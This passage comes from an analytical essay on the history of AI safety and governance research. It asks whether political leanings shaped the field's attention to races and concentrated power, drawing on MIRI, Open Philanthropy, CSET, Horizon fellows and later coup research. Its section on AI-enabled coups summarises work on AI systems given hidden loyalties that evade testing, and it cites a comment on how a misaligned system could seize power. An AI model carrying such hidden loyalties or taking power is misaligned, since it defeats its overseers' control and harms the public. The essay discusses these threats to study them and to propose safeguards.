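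For 2016 to 2018, then, MIRI fits the strong version's prediction that insiders would carry on working on the goals of machines.

### The turn to policy

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy change, though it would continue to support some technical research. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. Longterm Wiki quotes MIRI's admission that its main research initiative had "largely failed".

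In 2017 MIRI had seen the prospect of early AGI as a reason to do more research. By 2024 it thought the research would not be finished in time, so it wanted governments to provide more time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

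MIRI's leaders had changed roles but stayed at the institute. Bourgon became chief executive, Soares became president, and Yudkowsky chaired the board. More had changed below them. A member of MIRI's communications team described a new Technical Governance Team, some work in Washington and much less alignment research than before, in a discussion that Roko started on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader of MIRI's strategy update (2024) wondered whether people recruited for their technical knowledge could do this kind of work.

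MIRI held the same position at the end of 2025, after Yudkowsky and Soares had published a book arguing for it. MIRI (2025) wrote that companies were racing to create superintelligence, that the world needed to stop them, and that this would require international coordination.

MIRI's turn to races and treaties appears to contradict the prediction that a group with the same politics will keep the same topics, but it came six years too late to explain anything about 2016 to 2018. MIRI's main fear was still misalignment. Its staff worried that a race might produce a machine nobody could control, not that the winner might rule everyone else. A critic could fairly say that MIRI was trying a new remedy for the same problem.

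But that defence is a problem for the weak version, which says that politics influenced the choice of remedies. Yudkowsky, who has described his politics as broadly libertarian, now wants governments to prohibit a technology everywhere, and few remedies could be less libertarian. Enforcement would probably require inspectors with access to computers in every country, which Caplan would see as a step towards the world government he feared. Yudkowsky's politics may have changed, but MIRI's stated reasons are about the state of research and the prospects for a treaty.

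### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky started the charity evaluator GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007 and later led Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described going from sceptic to advocate. A longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains his original doubts. He first heard Yudkowsky's arguments in 2007 and found them fascinating, but hardly any experts endorsed them, so he assumed the experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to give. He guessed the main counterargument was the difference between tools and agents. A tool, such as a map program, suggests a route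 and leaves the driving to a person, whereas an agent acts on its own. MIRI's supporters had no good explanation of why future AI would be an agent. Its staff also seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of anyone else. Karnofsky published his doubts at length in 2012, but left out the last one.

Karnofsky then moved to San Francisco, where he met people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's subject but had no particular reasons for dismissing it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, thought its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it attracted a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real. None of the critics Karnofsky read used the argument about tools.

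Reports from the 2015 Puerto Rico conference convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. Progress in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, led him to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. He also thought MIRI had become better organised. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

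Karnofsky does not list politics among these reasons. People are poor judges of their own motives, and one of his reasons was social, as he had come to think better of effective altruists in general. He admitted that he might be in an echo chamber. Still, he wrote the account in 2016, when the events were recent, and included several embarrassing details about his earlier judgement.

The account also shows founders influencing the field through persuasion. Thiel's money had supported MIRI from early on, whereas Open Philanthropy's arrived after Bostrom's book had helped to convince Karnofsky, who had been sceptical. Open Philanthropy's donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, also differed politically from the libertarian Thiel, and pledged $20 million to help Democrats in the 2016 election. They had been funding Karnofsky's work for years, which weakens the case for treating them as the new people with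 different politics that the political-composition explanation needs. Karnofsky's opinion of AI risk changed between 2012 and 2016, but there is no sign that the donors' politics changed with it.

### The case for funding governance

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky argued for spending more on the subject. He was concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 per cent or more.

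The first danger he described was misuse. He thought transformative AI could be an enormously powerful tool for "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions", with possibly permanent effects. He then described accidents, including misalignment, which he thought a race between institutions would make more likely. He did not want misuse to dominate people's thinking, but he was especially interested in frameworks for preventing it. He wanted more institutions to work out how governments, companies and researchers should respond to different scenarios.

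Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, was asking for research on concentrated power a year before Dafoe drafted the Oxford agenda and two months before the first AI Now symposium. Karnofsky was less interested in unemployment and inequality because he expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract other funders.

His view of regulation resembles what the weak version predicts. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably do more harm than good, by slowing useful systems that posed few risks or driving research underground or abroad. He was willing to fund institutions that would study when governments should intervene, even if those institutions ended up arguing against intervention for the foreseeable future.

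### Muehlhauser and the grants

Muehlhauser, an insider who had moved MIRI towards mathematics, left in 2015 for Open Philanthropy and eventually ran its grants for AI governance. The move changed his work, though perhaps not his interests. He had been collecting questions about races and strategy since 2012, and in his new job he could pay people to answer them.

Muehlhauser found it hard to choose what to fund. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, he explained that it was often unclear whether a policy would help or harm. Stricter rules in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or they might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. He gave an example of how much the risk of harm can reduce a grant's value. A $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. If it also has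 a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth only 20, so each unit of benefit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000.

The table shows four of the most important grants. The last column comes from rough guesses in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* about how much of each grant supported governance work.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Share for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
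| 2017 | Yale, for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI | $299,320 | Over 90% |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 35–90% |
| 2018 | Oxford, for Dafoe's research | $429,770 | Over 90% |
| 2019 | Georgetown, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55,000,000 | Over 90% |

Open Philanthropy explained at the time that the Yale money paid for two research assistants and part of Dafoe's move to Bostrom's institute. From 2016 to 2019, it made 19 grants that were at least partly for governance, eight of them almost entirely. The only one of those eight made in 2016 went to Robin Hanson, the economist who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008.

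The rapid growth came later. Open Philanthropy made 17 governance-related grants in 2020 alone, almost as many as in the previous four years together. By then the recipients included the World Economic Forum and several Washington think tanks. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, had worked at Bostrom's institute and been a research associate at MIRI. In his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Dewey treated the way powerful actors respond to advanced AI as a class of risk separate from misalignment. People from the founders' institutes therefore helped to choose what to fund, and they treated power as part of the subject.

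### The Georgetown centre

The $55 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was about 75 times the two grants for Dafoe combined. Over five years, it came to $11 million a year, nearly five times MIRI's 2017 budget. Muehlhauser investigated the grant, which was Open Philanthropy's largest up to that time. Only two years earlier, the funder had been lukewarm about policy projects.

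Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) explains the reasoning. Officials concerned with national security tended to equate technological superiority with safety, but a country can be ahead and still have an accident or enter a war unintentionally. Pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make both more likely. The new centre would give officials better advice, beginning with AI. Open Philanthropy still feared premature regulation and worried that the centre depended heavily on its director, Jason Matheny.

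Matheny had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation and, before that, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy and then spent nine months in Beijing as an affiliate of Dafoe's group. Other founding staff came from the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and a military appeals court. Most of the team were newcomers to AI risk, but an insider chose the grant, and people with ties to the founders' circle recruited the team.

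Toner described the centre's aims in an interview, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). She had just told a congressional commission on China that AI was more like a very general set of methods than like a rocket, which a country can keep within its borders. She sometimes replaced "AI" with "advanced statistics" to see whether a proposal still made sense. She thought it premature to call the competition with China an arms race.

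She also had second thoughts about the 2018 report on malicious use. People at its workshop had wanted a report that everyone could support, with obvious "good guys and bad guys", and she felt that this framing sidelined surveillance. The Chinese government's treatment of Muslims in Xinjiang had since made that hard to justify. News events seem to have broadened an insider's idea of the problem.

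Because CSET studied national security, it naturally focused on states. If Open Philanthropy had given $55 million to a centre on competition law, the field might have paid more attention to companies. The funder was open about choosing national security because it was looking for the highest stakes and expected governments' decisions to matter most.

### Criticism of the funder's influence

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022 with a grant of nearly $3 million. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy.

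Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI legislation, and that using it on distant dangers would leave present ones unaddressed. His version of the distraction argument is better than Crawford's in 2016, because serious attempts at legislation really are scarce.

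Raji also objected to licensing advanced AI, which Matheny and another RAND researcher were recommending. She argued that only the largest companies could meet the requirements, so licensing would protect them from competitors. Open Philanthropy had close ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for people with such backers to help write the rules.

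Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit back into philanthropy. Levine added that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones, though many experts told Politico the opposite. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or tell fellows which policies to support. CSET and RAND said they reached their own conclusions.

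The evidence that Open Philanthropy spread its priorities is fairly good. In a 2022 document, it invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said that it valued ideological diversity. Fellows chosen partly for their existing interests would not need to be told to pursue them. The evidence that the funder was protecting the companies is weaker. Altman wanted licensing, but Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, opposed it. Five weeks after the article appeared, Toner and her fellow directors at OpenAI fired Altman, which would be surprising if the network existed to serve his company.

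The licensing proposal also makes the funder's earlier dislike of regulation look less ideological, because a libertarian's objection would not normally disappear as the technology improved. In 2016 Karnofsky opposed rules for systems he considered mostly harmless. By 2023 the systems were far more capable, and people his organisation funded were asking for strict controls.

In 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made much the same complaint about Horizon and noted that effective altruists and national security hawks both tended to support controls on exports to China.

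Some effective altruists thought the funder too cautious. A commenter in the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA* cited the campaigner Holly Elmore, who had written that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they feared losing influence with the companies. In response to misconceptions about its grants, Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser has said that it turns down most proposals it sees and that a refusal does not reveal the reason. Both points apply to any large funder, but they mean an outsider cannot tell from the refusals alone whether Elmore was right.

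## The return of concern about concentrated power after 2024

In 2018 Allan Dafoe put "robust totalitarianism" first among the dangers of advanced AI. Seven years later, people in the same field were describing AI-driven concentration of power as a problem that hardly anyone had worked on. Their renewed interest allows a second test of the political-composition explanation, which is better in one respect because effective altruists had been mostly left of centre for several years. If their politics stayed the same while interest in the subject revived, some other change must explain the revival.

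### How few people worked on it

In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) wrote that she knew of a few dozen people working on the problem at a handful of organisations, fewer of them full time. As of September 2025 she had found only one public grant round on it, worth $4 million, though private funding was also available. In 2019, Open Philanthropy had given almost 14 times as much to the Georgetown centre in a single grant.

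Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people, or perhaps ten times Hadshar's number. Both counts are imprecise, and they cover different employers.

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the renamed Open Philanthropy, commented on *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's announcement of the work. The grantmaker thought effective altruists and AI safety researchers had historically concentrated on misalignment, and wasn't sure this had proved the right choice. The grantmaker wanted ten times as many people doing useful work on concentrated power by 2027, and described the area as still "virgin territory".

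That is an exaggeration, given what Caplan, Bostrom and Dafoe had written. Hadshar's count is also narrow, covering only extreme concentration brought about by AI. She acknowledged that many people in governments, courts, universities and campaign groups work against milder forms. The count probably excludes most of the AI Now Institute's staff. Still, the field had listed the danger since 2002, and by 2025 few researchers worked on it full-time.

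### Coups and gradual disempowerment

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) asked how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize a state. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research institute concerned with AI strategy. Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. These people's ability to refuse spreads power through society.

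AI systems better than the best human experts could remove that protection in three ways. A leader could replace staff with systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone could give systems a secret loyalty that testers fail to detect. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

The size of an AI workforce matters because a large one could substitute for many willing helpers. Davidson and colleagues used a forecast that the largest AI company would have computing power of about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The company could therefore run between 1 million and 10 billion AI systems, if each is as efficient as a brain. Even the low end is two thirds of Amazon's workforce of 1.5 million people.

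Dafoe had already warned that autonomous weapons would let a dictator rule without the consent of soldiers. Davidson and colleagues paid more attention to companies than he had. They thought the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup were leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

Their proposed safeguards apply to both companies and governments:

- developers should forbid their systems to help with coups, and audit them for secret loyalties;
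- their security should be strong enough to stop senior executives, too, from tampering with the systems;
- several independent parties should have access to the most capable systems;
- governments should buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup;
- countries should avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

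Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards. But they thought some would be hard for one person to undo, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try.

This work doesn't replace concern about misalignment. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could easily take power for itself. Audits for hidden loyalties would help against both dangers.

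*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described how people could lose control without anyone planning it. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies and governments need people to work, buy things and pay taxes, so they have to take some account of what people want. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, competition will push employers to use it. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will then have less reason to represent its citizens. Rich companies can also use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to stop.

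Kulveit and colleagues wrote that misuse and sudden takeover by misaligned AI had motivated most earlier work on existential risk from AI. They admitted that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for preventing a gradual loss of human control.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, treats such scenarios as a new class of risk model and identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. The underlying worry dates back to at least 2018, when Dafoe's fourth danger was a slow loss of values through competition. It is only partly a worry about concentrated power, because the process could end with no human in charge.

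### The same explanation with the politics reversed

Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, offered a political explanation for the field's priorities. In a talk to effective altruists in Boston shortly before the 2024 presidential election, published the following year, he described two ways of worrying about AI.

People who fear anarchy worry that AI might let a few terrorists make biological weapons, or let a small company do enormous damage, and their natural remedy is central control. Ngo thought this view appealed most to Democrats and East Coast elites, who had watched Silicon Valley engineers gain influence over the whole country. Others fear concentrated power, whether officials, companies or AI systems hold it, and would naturally want to spread AI widely. Ngo associated this view with Republicans, the West Coast and Elon Musk. He guessed that most of his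 audience leaned towards the fear of anarchy. He leaned the other way, and later described himself in the comments as right-wing.

Chiang and the later critics argued that libertarian technologists overlooked the power of companies. Ngo also attributed an oversight to a group's politics, but he argued that a field whose members were mostly left of centre underrated the danger of giving too much power to the state. He did not claim to have shown this, and told the audience to improve on his model rather than believe it. He thought both fears were reasonable and wanted a system of checks and balances, like the US Constitution, that both sides could trust.

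Several commenters objected to his picture of the left. One pointed out that left-wing critics had spent years attacking the unaccountable power of large technology companies, and that antitrust law exists to break up concentrations of power. The same commenter thought many of these critics also distrusted the state. They disliked the data company Palantir's ties to the security services, and some saw Musk's cost-cutting work for the Trump administration as an attempt to take personal control of the federal bureaucracy. Another commenter, who read mostly left-leaning forums, found worry about AI companies in almost all of them. People there who thought AI art was terrible still expected it to take jobs, because it only had to be cheaper than human work.

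Ngo conceded the point about companies but not the one about the state. He replied that people inside the establishment find it hard to oppose the growth of state power, and that among the people he knew in AI governance, those with government connections were the most worried about anarchy.

The commenters were right about the left in general, but that answers only part of Ngo's argument. As the first commenter admitted, virtually none of these opponents of the technology companies belonged to the AI safety community. The AI Now Institute, for example, calls in *A Roadmap for Action* for reining in unaccountable power and organising workers to protect public institutions from "AI-enabled capture", but the institute came from outside the field.

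Within the field, the evidence for Ngo's view is mixed. The 2023 push for licensing fits it well, since licensing gives the state a veto over who may build advanced AI. But Dafoe's warning about totalitarianism and Davidson and colleagues' attention to heads of state fit it badly.

The critics' explanation and Ngo's can both be true, because they concern different kinds of power. Together they predict that libertarian researchers will focus on government power and overlook corporate power, and that left-leaning researchers will do the opposite. The founders' early writing fits the first prediction fairly well, but the later field doesn't fit the second, since its members wrote about both kinds of power. The claim that politics made the field neglect "power" could be made about almost any group unless it specifies whose power.

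Politics has a clearer influence on remedies. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that many safeguards may just move the danger elsewhere. Government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. She said that if people had to choose between the US government and Google as dictator of the world, some would definitely pick the government and others would definitely pick Google. People who trust Google's competence will want different safeguards from people who trust elected government, as the weak version of the explanation predicts.

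### Why centralisation had seemed safe

Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and helped found the Georgetown centre, gave a more specific account of what had changed in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). She borrowed a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between "dynamism", a world of constant experiment and competition, and "stasis", a world that people try to plan and control. She thought some of AI safety's favourite policies promoted stasis, though she did not think AI safety inherently did.

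Her examples included Bostrom's argument that some future inventions might require worldwide surveillance, efforts to keep dangerous AI in few hands, and the licensing proposals. She had helped run two workshops on licensing in August 2023, which concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least then. She also criticised the long-standing assumption that having fewer leading AI projects would be safer, and cited as an example the 2013 race model, which leaves out what the winner does with its power.

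The founders' work on races may have made concentrated power look less alarming. Toner noted that people in AI safety had long discussed permanent totalitarianism but, in her experience, had only recently begun to treat it as a reason to doubt centralised solutions to misalignment. She credited Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with promoting such ideas inside the community. She also singled out Jeremy Howard, an outsider who took advanced AI seriously but thought centralised power was more dangerous than misaligned superintelligence.

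In April 2025, Kokotajlo published AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, in which he explained why he had changed his mind about openness. He had once opposed it because he thought it would intensify the race, much as Bostrom had argued in 2016. He had also thought that the best protection against bad people seizing power was for good people to build AGI first. He now believed that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He argued that secrecy would hide AGI development from the public but not from the Chinese government, just as the Manhattan Project had hidden the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also warned that secrecy would leave a tiny group in control, and that even good people might abuse that much power.

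He proposed a compromise. Companies would tell the public what their best systems could do, publish their safety arguments and let thousands of outside researchers test the systems, while keeping the models themselves away from terrorists.

Toner's essay fits poorly with the critics' version of the political-composition explanation, which blames libertarians for the neglect of concentrated power. She read Postrel on the recommendation of Adam Thierer, whom she called a libertarian, and used the book to warn against concentrated power, so libertarian ideas were helping to correct that neglect. Toner also applied these ideas to companies, doubting that Postrel would celebrate a world where rich corporations compete and most people cannot take part.

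### What revived the subject

People already in the field revived the concern about concentrated power. The table lists some of those who worked on it in the 2020s and what they had done before.

| Person | Earlier work in the field | Later work on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Shulman | Papers on arms races, 2009–2013 | A 2023 paper on how AI could preserve institutions indefinitely |
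| Cullen O'Keefe | The Windfall Clause | Proposals to make AI systems follow the law |
| Rose Hadshar | Thanked in Dafoe's 2018 agenda | The coup report and the 80,000 Hours profile |
| Tom Davidson | Research on how fast AI might improve | The coup report |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy, Dafoe's group and the Georgetown centre | The essay on dynamism |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Research at OpenAI | The essay on secrecy |

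AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) describes Davidson as having studied the speed of AI progress and "more recently" coups. Everyone in the table was already in the field before the revival, although not all would count as insiders under the 2016 cut-off. The revival therefore came largely from existing researchers updating their views.

More outsiders later joined the argument. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepted that AI might help people build biological weapons, but objected to a few private companies deciding who could work on the most advanced systems. He wanted a research commons with enough money to compete. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, rejected the choice between a few dominant laboratories and powerful open models without safety oversight.

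Ngo wrote that OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023 had done more than anything else to shake him out of complacency, and that Musk's purchase of Twitter probably came second. But Toner, who was on that board, mentioned the crisis in her essay only to deny that Altman's firing had been a safety plot, and Kokotajlo gave other reasons for changing his mind.

American politics probably helped the subject spread, but it is a poor explanation of how the revival began, since Kokotajlo was circulating his draft by the middle of 2024, before Donald Trump won the election. Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, the month Trump returned to office. The report on coups came out in April, when readers had more immediate reasons to think about the limits on a president.

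Hadshar tried to keep party politics out of her profile for 80,000 Hours. She had started writing about coups, and 80,000 Hours published an earlier version as *AI-enabled power grabs*. She said in her interview that she preferred the duller title "Extreme power concentration" partly because people were less likely to fight about it. She also wanted to cover dangers other than coups.

Progress in AI explains the timing best. Hadshar said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its current level. Kokotajlo thought there was a good chance of AGI before the end of the decade, and Davidson and colleagues cited similar forecasts from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A dictator who needs no soldiers is a more urgent problem if the technology may be ten years away than if it may be fifty. But faster progress also makes misalignment more urgent,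 so it can't fully explain why people turned to power. Another part of the explanation is that Kokotajlo had come to doubt that putting the right people in charge would be enough.

It is less certain that attention rose, fell and rose again. GovAI's lists for 2018 to 2020 contain just one work mainly about who controls AI, and there is no comparable count for later years. Researchers may have dropped the subject after 2018, or they may never have done much more than mention it. Either way, interest grew after 2024 in a community that had been mostly left of centre for years, so that political leaning cannot by itself explain the increase.

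Politics could still have affected how people responded to events. A left-leaning community might notice the dangers of presidential power more readily under a Republican. That would explain some of the interest in 2025, but not Kokotajlo's 2024 draft. It also would not explain why Ngo, who hoped the Republicans would win, was warning about concentrated power while a Democrat was president.

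## The cases compared, and explanations other than politics

The revival after 2024 came mostly from people already in the field. Between 2015 and 2018 the pattern differed from group to group.

| Group | Who started the work | Politics on record | Who paid | First problems | First remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Bostrom, an insider, then Dafoe, a newcomer | Bostrom a former Extropian; Dafoe's unknown | Musk, Open Philanthropy | Races, bad actors, totalitarianism | Cooperation, a voluntary profit-sharing clause |
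| Cambridge | Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, insiders; Cave, a newcomer | Cave a critic of rule by the intelligent; the others' unknown | Leverhulme Trust, Musk | Talk of an AI race, misuse | Careful language, wider participation |
| OpenAI | Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, all insiders | Backers ranged from Thiel to Hoffman | The founders and their backers | One company controlling AI | A rival laboratory, open publication |
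| AI Now | Crawford and Whittaker, newcomers | Critics of corporate power; no party on record | Foundations and some companies | Discrimination, surveillance, employers' power | Audits, regulation, worker representation |
| MIRI | Yudkowsky, an insider | Broadly libertarian | Thiel and many others | Misalignment | Technical research |
| Open Philanthropy | Karnofsky, an insider | Donors who supported Democrats | Moskovitz and Tuna | Misuse and accidents | Research before regulation |

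The next table shows whether each of the strong version's four predictions held for each group up to 2018. "Undecidable" means the evidence is missing or the prediction hardly applies.

| Prediction | Oxford | Cambridge | OpenAI | AI Now | MIRI | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 insiders wrote little about races and power | Failed | Undecidable | Failed | Undecidable | Failed | Undecidable |
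| Newcomers with different politics started the work | Undecidable | Failed | Failed | Met | Undecidable | Failed |
| Insiders did not change topic | Failed | Failed | Undecidable | Undecidable | Met | Failed |
| Topics stayed the same where politics did | Failed | Undecidable | Undecidable | Met | Met | Failed |

The predictions failed eleven times and succeeded four times, but these are not independent tests because the same few people and donors appear in several columns. The first-row failures for Oxford and MIRI also concern states and individual programmers, and the prediction would succeed for both if it covered only companies. Oxford's second mark can't be decided because Bostrom won the money for the 2015 centre, but Dafoe, whose politics are unknown, founded GovAI.

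All four successes involve AI Now and MIRI. AI Now's founders had different politics and kept to their subjects, as the critics would expect, but this supports the strong version only if we count AI Now as part of the field. MIRI's mathematicians kept doing mathematics, but they might well have done the same if they had been socialists.

### Counting authors

To separate updating from entry, we need a list of the same field at two dates. The Future of Humanity Institute kept a publication list, and GovAI described its 2018 work in an annual report. A larger source would be better. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled a database of research on the safety of advanced AI, but they aimed for full coverage only from 2016, and organisations often had no complete records from before then.

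The count follows three rules:

- The field consists of the first authors of works on advanced AI in the two Oxford lists. Works on jobs, self-driving cars, brain emulation, ordinary machine learning or existential risk in general do not count, and neither do reading lists.
- A work counts as governance if it is mainly about what governments, companies or other people do with AI. Forecasts do not count.
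- A work belongs to a period if any version of it appeared then. The race model therefore counts for 2013, although the institute lists it under 2016, when a journal published it.

Nine people qualify for 2013–2015, and only Stuart Armstrong led a governance paper (11 per cent). Thirteen qualify for 2017–2018, and five of them led governance work (38 per cent): Bostrom, Brundage, Dafoe, Garfinkel and Ding. Armstrong, Bostrom, Brundage and Owain Evans appear in both periods. One of these four worked on governance in the first period and two did in the second, so updating contributes 4/13 × (1/2 − 1/4), or about 8 percentage points. The table gives the full result and how it changes under other rules.

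| Coding | Updating | Exit | Entry | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | 8 | 4 | 15 | 27 |
| Dafoe counts as an insider | 15 | 4 | 9 | 28 |
| Brundage counts as a newcomer | 0 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Forecasts count as governance | 8 | 4 | 31 | 43 |

Under the main rules, entry contributes about twice as much as updating. But if Dafoe's long interest in AI makes him an insider who had not yet turned to governance, updating contributes more.

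Reclassifying Brundage as a newcomer has the opposite effect: updating falls to zero, because Bostrom's move into governance cancels out Armstrong's return to technical work. Brundage is in the first period because of his 2015 review of *Superintelligence*, and the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes also lists a 2014 article of his on the limitations and risks of machine ethics, but he did not join Bostrom's institute until 2016. Updating also falls to zero if Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, counts as working on governance from the start.

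With so few people, one coding decision can reverse the result. Entry contributes something under every coding, but the count is not enough to establish that it mattered more than updating.

Counting every author instead of only the first gives an even wider range. Twenty-eight people wrote the governance works of 2017–2018. Twenty-six of them wrote the report on malicious use, and the other two were Bostrom and Ding. Seven were clearly insiders (Bostrom, Brundage, Evans, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Roman Yampolskiy). Five were newcomers under the 2016 cut-off (Dafoe, Flynn, Garfinkel, Ding and Jack Clark). The other 16 are hard to classify. Heather Roff, for example, won a 2015 safety grant to study human control of AI-driven weapons, which some people would count as work on advanced-AI risk and others would not.

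Newcomers therefore made up between 18 and 75 per cent of the authors, or between 14 and 71 per cent if Dafoe was an insider. Authorship is also a poor measure of who did the work. Joanna Bryson (2018), one of the 26 authors, remarked that apparently only one other author had done less than she had.

### AlphaGo and the progress of deep learning

AlphaGo's winning match in March 2016 explains why Dafoe wrote to Bostrom when he did. But the Future of Life Institute's call for a policy centre, Bostrom's proposal, the founding of OpenAI and the Leverhulme Trust's grant to Cambridge all date from 2015, so the match cannot explain them.

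Bostrom finished his paper on openness a month after the match, but he had planned it earlier. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* that the paper covered subjects from the centre's original grant application.

Opening dates can make the AlphaGo match look more important than it was. Belfield lists nine new groups concerned with AI's effects on society, seven of which opened after the match. One of the seven, the Leverhulme Centre, opened in October 2016 but had won its funding in December 2015, before the match. Belfield dates AI Now to November 2017, but it held its first symposium in July 2016.

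The longer period of progress in deep learning fits the dates better. Dafoe gave Wiblin and Harris the example of Frostbite, an Atari game that machines could barely play from 2013 to the middle of 2015. By the end of 2015 they played it better than people, though anyone extending the earlier trend might have expected them to match people between 2050 and 2100.

Such surprises explain why more people took advanced AI seriously in 2015, but not why some of them chose to study governments and companies. AlphaGo led Dafoe to work on governance but led MIRI to do more technical research.

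### New money

The grants of 2015, unlike technical progress, explain how people could study AI policy for a living. Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute paid out $2 million a year for three years. By 2015, Open Philanthropy was already describing research in law, ethics, economics and policy as something a donor could fund.

Funding is a weaker explanation of why governance took up a larger share of the field. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that non-technical funding had grown more slowly than the field as a whole. If funding alone had determined what researchers worked on, the field would have become more technical.

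The largest sums also came after Oxford had chosen its subject. By the end of 2018, according to GovAI, Open Philanthropy had awarded its parent institute £13.3 million and the Future of Life Institute had given $276,000. The Future of Life Institute had more of Musk's money to give that year. In its *2018 Annual Report* (2019), it thanks him for making possible $2 million in grants to ten projects on safe and beneficial AGI.

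### Rivalry between states

China published its AI plan in July 2017, and in September Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Neither event can have started the work on AI races, because Bostrom's centre had proposed it in 2015. The Asilomar principles of January 2017 had also warned against cutting corners on safety, and Dafoe was drafting his agenda in the same month that China published its plan.

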